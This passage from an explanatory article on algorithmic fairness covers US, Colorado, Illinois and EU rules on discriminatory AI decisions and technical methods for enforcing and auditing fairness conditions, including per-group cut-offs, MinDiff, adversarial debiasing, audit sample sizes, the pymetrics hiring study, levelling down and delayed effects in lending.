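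The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, are next in line to be rescinded. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed references to them from its own regulations on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how the other agencies apply them.

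According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Courts need not follow it. A rejected applicant can still sue over a hiring tool and use a low selection ratio as evidence, but can expect little help from the federal government.

### State laws on AI

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department sought to join the case with an equal-protection challenge. The state agreed to delay enforcement.

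Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems used for "consequential decisions". It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement for organisations that use these systems to run risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

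In 2024, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that, from January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Neither the amendment nor the duty that Colorado abandoned specifies a fairness condition.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these systems, including tools for recruitment, university admissions, credit scoring, public benefits and some police uses. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

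Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities get a longer transition instead of a permanent exemption. If a city introduced a model for deciding welfare eligibility in November 2027 and left it unchanged, the city would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The Act does not specify a fairness condition. One provider could test for equal recall and another for equal selection rates, and each would have to explain why its test was suitable. EU discrimination law already applies to these systems, regardless of when the Act's requirements take effect.

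A test for ethnic bias needs data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive, along with data on health and religion. Sex and age are not in this category. The amended Act now lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive data to detect and correct serious bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* also requires the organisation to record why it needs the data, not to share it with other parties, and to delete it once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. The ban on sharing may make it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

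For users of high-risk systems and everyone involved with other AI systems, this is only a permission, and the article states that it creates no obligation to test. Under the article, a city may therefore choose whether to collect the data it needs to compare false positive rates by ethnicity. If the Act requires documentation for a system, the national authorities that enforce discrimination law can request it through the market regulator when they need it for their work.

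## Putting the condition into a system and checking that it holds

Developers can build a fairness condition into a system in three ways. They can change the training data, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted past cases. They can change what the model learns from the data. Or they can leave the model alone and choose a separate cut-off for each group. Someone then has to check that the condition holds for the people the system is used on, and find out who is worse off because of it.

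### Separate cut-offs

To set cut-offs, a developer needs past cases with scores and recorded outcomes, ideally cases the model did not train on. The chosen condition determines whose scores matter. For a recall of 80% in Group B of the running example, the developer ranks the group's 250 actual positives by score and puts the cut-off just below the 200th. For a false positive rate of 20%, the developer ranks the 750 actual negatives and puts the cut-off just below the 150th. For a selection rate of 35%, the developer ranks everyone in the group and puts the cut-off just below the 350th. When an agency has a fixed number of places, the recall-balancing algorithm from Los Angeles sets the length of each group's list, which has the same effect as setting cut-offs.

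A single cut-off per group usually can't satisfy equalized odds, because lowering it raises recall and the false positive rate together, so the two can't be set separately. Hardt and colleagues let a system use two cut-offs within a group and decide at random for people who score between them. This randomness makes decisions less accurate in the group that the model predicts better, until that group's rates match the other's.

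Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that the most profitable way to satisfy precision parity is sometimes to select the least promising members of a group. Suppose a lender breaks even on applicants with a 50% chance of repaying. In a large group, all 1,000 applicants have a 60% chance. In a small group, 100 applicants have a 60% chance and 100 have a 90% chance. If the lender lends to the large group, its precision there is 60%, and to match that in the small group it must refuse the 100 best applicants. Under selection-rate parity, equal recall or equal false positive rates, the most profitable rule always selects people from the top of each group's ranking.

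Separate cut-offs also require data on each person's group at the time of the decision. That data is often missing, and American employers cannot legally use different cut-offs by race or sex even when they have it. Both problems have led developers to build the condition into training.

### Penalising differences in scores

A model normally learns by adjusting itself to reduce its prediction errors. MinDiff, a method from Google, adds a second quantity to reduce:

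total loss = prediction error + λ × difference between the two groups' scores.

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value puts more weight on closing the gap. Training requires group labels for only some of the people in the data, and the finished model doesn't require any.

The fairness condition depends on which people the penalty compares. The penalty must compare only actual positives from each group to equalise recall, and only actual negatives to equalise false positive rates. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements*, part of the documentation for Google's machine-learning software, acknowledges that selecting people with negative outcomes to fix false positives may seem odd.

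It is easy to select the wrong people when writing the code. Another guide from TensorFlow shows how to close a gap in false negative rates between women and men. Its first piece of code correctly selects actual positives, but the alternative it describes as equivalent selects actual negatives. A developer who copied the second version would balance false positive rates instead and might never notice, because the program would run normally.

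Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, compared two ways to measure the difference in scores. The older one penalises any correlation between score and group. Theirs compares the whole distribution of scores, using the similarity k between pairs of people:

average k within the first group + average k within the second − 2 × average k across the groups.

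With a suitable k, this is zero only if the two groups' distributions are the same, and then any cut-off applied to both gives them equal rates. Zero correlation guarantees less, because two groups can have the same average score and still have different rates at the cut-off.

They tested both penalties on Adult, a standard set of American census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for women and men differed by 12 points. The new penalty brought the gap below one point with accuracy still above 83%, while the correlation penalty never got it below two points. In one of Google's own products, where selection was unwelcome, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.2 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.8 times with the new one, a large improvement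 but still far from balance.

### An adversary that guesses the group

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had tried another approach in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They wanted a fair model for situations where little information about group membership is available during training and none afterwards.

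One method uses a neural network with two outputs. The network first turns a person's data into a set of internal features. One output uses these features to predict the outcome, and the other, called the adversary, uses them to predict the person's sex. Training makes the adversary as accurate as possible, while adjusting the shared part of the network to make it less accurate. It does this by reversing the adversary's error signal before passing it back to the shared part. If even a good adversary can't predict sex from the features, outcome predictions based on those features can't depend on sex either.

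Beutel and colleagues noticed that the adversary's training data determine which fairness condition results. If the adversary is trained only on actual positives, the features no longer predict sex among actual positives, which leads to equal recall. Training it only on actual negatives leads to equal false positive rates instead. Earlier researchers who used adversaries had seldom stated which condition they were aiming for.

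The researchers tested this on the Adult data, in which 67% of the people were men, 30.6% of the men earned more than $50,000, and only 15% of the high earners were women. The network had one layer of 128 internal features. The adversary trained on a separate sample, usually of 2,000 people, which contained only high earners, only low earners, or equal numbers of each. The sample had either the population's mix of women and men or equal numbers of both. The researchers ran each version ten times, measured its results on 8,140 other people, and averaged them.

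Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate and had these gaps between women and men:

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted to earn more than $50,000) | 19.1 points |
| Recall (among high earners) | 5.9 points |
| False positive rate (among low earners) | 10.8 points |

The results broadly matched the theory. Training the adversary on high earners narrowed the gap in recall most, training it on low earners narrowed the gap in false positive rates most, and training it on both narrowed every gap. Samples with equal numbers of women and men worked much better than samples with the population's mix and gave more consistent results across runs, though they reduced accuracy more. Even a sample of 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, made a clear difference. These results come from one data set and a small network, so they are better evidence for the link between the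 adversary's training data and the fairness condition than for how well the method would work elsewhere.

### Why pooling both outcomes is not equalized odds

Training an adversary on both actual positives and actual negatives gives equalized odds only if the adversary also receives each person's actual outcome as an input. Training it on actual positives alone gives balance among them, and the same is true of actual negatives.

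Suppose that a share q of a group's members in the adversary's sample are actual positives. The share of them whom the system selects is then

q × recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate.

When this quantity is the same in both groups, an adversary that sees only the decisions gets no information about group membership. The interpretation depends on q.

If the sample has the same mix as the population, q is each group's base rate and the formula gives that group's selection rate. Fooling the adversary then equalizes selection rates across the groups, as Beutel and colleagues concluded. When base rates differ, no useful system can have both equal selection rates and equalized odds.

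If the sample has equal numbers in all four combinations of group and outcome, q is one half in both groups. The formula becomes half the sum of recall and the false positive rate, so only the sum has to match. If recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 20% in one group, and they are 60% and 40% in the other, the adversary can guess the group no better than chance, although both rates differ by 20 points. An adversary that receives the internal features is more likely to detect a difference, but it also compares mixtures of actual positives and actual negatives, so group differences among the positives can offset those among the negatives.

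Beutel and colleagues used pooled samples with equal numbers of high and low earners, so they did not test the population mix that leads to selection-rate parity.

The remedy is to give the adversary the true outcome. It can then predict group membership separately for actual positives and actual negatives, so a gap in either rate improves its predictions, and the two gaps can't cancel out. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives the adversary the prediction and the true outcome. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives it the internal features and the true outcome, and averages its errors separately over the four combinations of group and outcome so that a large group can't dominate.

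Even with the right design, training may not reach the intended condition. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell found that their first models often ended up closer to selection-rate parity than to equalized odds, and they had to strengthen the adversary gradually to correct this. A developer therefore can't assume that a model meets a condition just because the training method was designed to produce it.

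### How many people a check needs

An audit estimates rates from a limited number of people. The margin of error for recall, at the usual 95% level, is about

1.96 × √[recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of actual positives].

With 50 actual positives and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points either way, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. For two such groups, the margin for the gap between their recalls is 16 points. These margins depend on the number of actual positives rather than the size of the group, and a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 5% has only 50 actual positives.

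An auditor who reports that two rates are "not significantly different" may simply have looked at too few people to detect a difference. In the running example, recall is 80% in both groups, but with 500 actual positives in Group A and 250 in Group B, the margin of error on the gap is still six points. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell found that the remaining 1.1-point recall gap in their adjusted model was not statistically significant, but with 590 women among the actual positives, the data are also compatible with a true gap of five points.

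It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, and to pass the system only if the whole range of plausible gaps lies within that limit. For a limit of five points and a recall near 80%, this requires about 490 actual positives in each group, even if the two measured rates are identical. The auditor should also test the system on different people from those the developer used to set the cut-offs. A developer can always find a cut-off that gives a recall of exactly 80% among 50 known people, but the same cut-off will give a different recall among the next 50.

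Smaller groups make all this harder. Suppose recall is 60% for older women and younger men and 100% for younger women and older men, with equal numbers of actual positives in each of the four groups. Recall is then 80% for women, men, older people and younger people, so the system passes tests by sex and by age despite gaps of 40 points. An auditor has to test the combinations to find these gaps, but each combination contains fewer people, and testing many combinations raises the risk of a false alarm, as with Berkeley's departments.

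### The level at which to test

The largest independent study of a deployed hiring tool shows how much an audit's result can depend on how the auditor pools the data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose models assess job applicants based on how they play a set of online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

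Taken together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants, and a combined selection rate of p, the test is

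z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

and a z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If an employer selects three of ten men and two of ten women, z is 0.5. If it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the ratio is the same but z is 5.2. The formula works for recall too, as long as n counts only actual positives.

They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Because they were running hundreds of tests, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

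| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio with all positions combined | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| – without the correction | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

The combined figures hid the problem because positions that favoured a group offset positions that did not. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The tool could select men and women at equal rates overall, but nobody would call it fair.

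Separating the data by department at Berkeley removed an apparent bias against women, whereas separating it by position here made a bias appear. In both cases, the auditor should test at the level where somebody makes the decision, which was the department at Berkeley and is the position here. New York City's guidance on its hiring law seems to conflict with this, since its example merges a vendor's data from several employers before calculating the ratios.

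Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. This was not enough, probably because it trained each model on the game results of at least 50 current employees and of random people from its database, and the applicants for a particular job may resemble neither group.

About 62% of applicants in the study did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups it covers. The study has no data on who would have done the job well, so it can't compare recall or show that any employer broke the law. The results may not apply to tools that read CVs.

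Testing each position separately can also miss a harm to individuals. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. If one model scores a person too low, the same company's other models may do so too, and an audit of a single employer would not detect this.

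### When the people change

A system that passes its first audit can fail later. Most training methods aim for balance on data that resemble the training data. *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022) adds another penalty to pursue a separate goal, balance that survives a change in the data. In Amsterdam, the gaps between groups reversed from the tests to the pilot, although a change in the applicants is only one possible reason.

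Suppose an agency shortens its application form and drops a question that had mainly helped to identify need in Group B. Scores in Group B fall, the cut-off stays the same, and the group's recall drops from 80% to 65%. That drop will stand out clearly if the agency measures recall on 250 actual positives in each period, before and after the change, but with only 50 in each it could easily be chance.

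Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. A bank may wait years to learn who repaid, but it can compare selection rates and scores every month. A sudden change in one group gives the bank a reason to check that group first, but it doesn't prove that recall has changed, since the group's base rate may have changed instead.

### Closing a gap by making a group worse off

An audit that reports only the gap does not show how the gap closed. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell published the full counts for their model on the Adult data, so readers can see how its gap closed.

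| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positives selected | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Recall | 55% | 55% | 63% | 57% |
| False positives | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Precision | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The model came close to equalized odds, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the recall gap closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men, while it found only two more high-earning women. Nearly all the additional women it selected were false positives. If selection meant a loan and a high income meant being able to repay, nearly all the additional loans to women would have gone to women who could not repay them.

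This is another case of levelling down. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) works out when levelling down has to happen and when it can't. The paper considers the best possible rule under selection-rate parity, equal recall or equal false positive rates, so its results don't depend on a particular training method. It assumes that people want to be selected, and calls the group with the lower rate disadvantaged.

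If the protected attribute may be used, the best rule lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the other, so the disadvantaged group's rate never falls and the other group's never rises. Precision moves the opposite way, because the people newly selected from the disadvantaged group are less likely to be actual positives than those already selected.

If the rule may not use the attribute, it can only favour or penalise features that are more common in one group, and some people, whom Yang and colleagues call "masked" candidates, have features typical of the other group. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 500 qualified men and 200 of 500 qualified women. To equalise recall, its model marks down a type of experience that is more common among men. This removes 120 qualified men, but also 20 qualified women who have the same experience. Recall falls from 60% for men and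 40% for women to 36% for both, so the policy has harmed the women it was meant to help. Both groups can gain if the model instead gives credit for experience more common among women.

A ban on using the attribute can therefore remove the guarantee that a fairness condition won't hurt the disadvantaged group. This is a serious drawback of the American rules on hiring, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are right, since they also protect people from being judged by their race or sex. The guarantee covers only the best possible rule, and a model trained on little data may do worse. If selection is a burden, the group whose selection rate rises suffers.

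An organisation can guard against levelling down by publishing each group's rates before and after the change and by setting a minimum, such as requiring that no group's recall fall below its original level. It could pay for additional places if necessary to meet that minimum.

### What happens to borrowers later

A decision can also harm a group through its later effects. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank whose loans change people's credit scores. A borrower who defaults loses more points than one who repays gains. In the paper's terms, a policy causes "active harm" if it lowers a group's average score, and "relative harm" if it leaves that average lower than a profit-maximising policy would.

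Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. Lending then raises a person's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. In a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 50% chance and 500 have a 10% chance. The bank makes a profit only on people with at least an 80% chance. In the other group, it lends to half of all the members and to 60% of those who would repay, and it keeps lending at these rates.

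| Policy | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 200 | 180 | 20 | +7.0 |
| Equal recall | 296 | 228 | 68 | +4.6 |
| Equal selection rates | 500 | 330 | 170 | −0.5 |

Here equal recall causes relative harm and equal selection rates cause active harm. Liu and colleagues prove that, depending on the numbers, either condition can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that in some cases equal selection rates lower it while equal recall does not. Maximising profit never lowers it, under the mild assumption that loans good for the bank are also good for the borrower's score. But if many people who would benefit from a loan fall just short of the bank's cut-off, the group can improve less under profit maximisation than it could have.

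The case for a fairness condition is stronger if the bank underestimates one group's chance of repaying. If the 300 people with a recorded 50% chance really have an 80% chance, lending to them adds an average of 20 points each, and equal selection rates raise the group's average by 13 points. A regulator should check whether the scores are accurate for that group before imposing a condition.

The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal does no harm, which is doubtful if the applicant then turns to a more expensive lender. Liu and colleagues also suggest aiming directly to improve the group's position by lending to everyone likely to benefit, as long as the bank can bear the cost. That requires a reliable estimate of how loans affect people, which few banks have.

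### The best available trade-offs

These side effects make it useful to know what a better-designed system could have achieved. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study the "Pareto frontier", the set of decision rules that can't be made fairer without serving the decision-maker less well, or vice versa. They measure fairness with a score based on the average benefit to each group. The score can represent any of the usual conditions or a different aim, such as helping the worst-off group.

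They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to each person's probability of being an actual positive, and that the cut-off may differ by group. This holds whether the developer changes the data, the training or the final decisions. A model trained with a penalty or an adversary can approach the frontier only by imitating separate cut-offs for each group. In one of their examples, a model with no access to the protected attribute did this because other features revealed the attribute.

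This fits with Yang and colleagues' results. The better the other features predict a person's group, the fewer masked candidates there are, and the more closely a model without the attribute can match the decisions made with separate cut-offs. This also makes the legal distinction between the two seem slight, because an employer that is not allowed to lower the cut-off for women might train a model that makes almost the same decisions without using sex as an input.

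Some rules on the frontier select the people with the lowest probabilities in a group. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz found this for precision parity, and Wilms and Heitz show that it can also happen when the fairness score measures how much a decision helps or harms each person. An organisation that searches for the best trade-off should check for such rules, and will usually want to exclude them.

Estimating the frontier takes less information than training a good model, because it requires only the distribution of the probabilities within each group. In a demonstration with two invented groups, Wilms and Heitz tried 1,000 cut-offs for each group, selecting either the people above the cut-off or those below it. This gave four million combinations, and they kept the ones that no other combination beat.

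The result could help at the last step of a disparate-impact claim, which depends on whether the employer had a better alternative. If a hiring tool lies well inside the frontier, some other rule would be fairer and work just as well for the employer. But the frontier includes rules that use race or sex openly, so the law may bar the employer from adopting the better rule. The person bringing the claim would still have to produce a lawful alternative that works as well.
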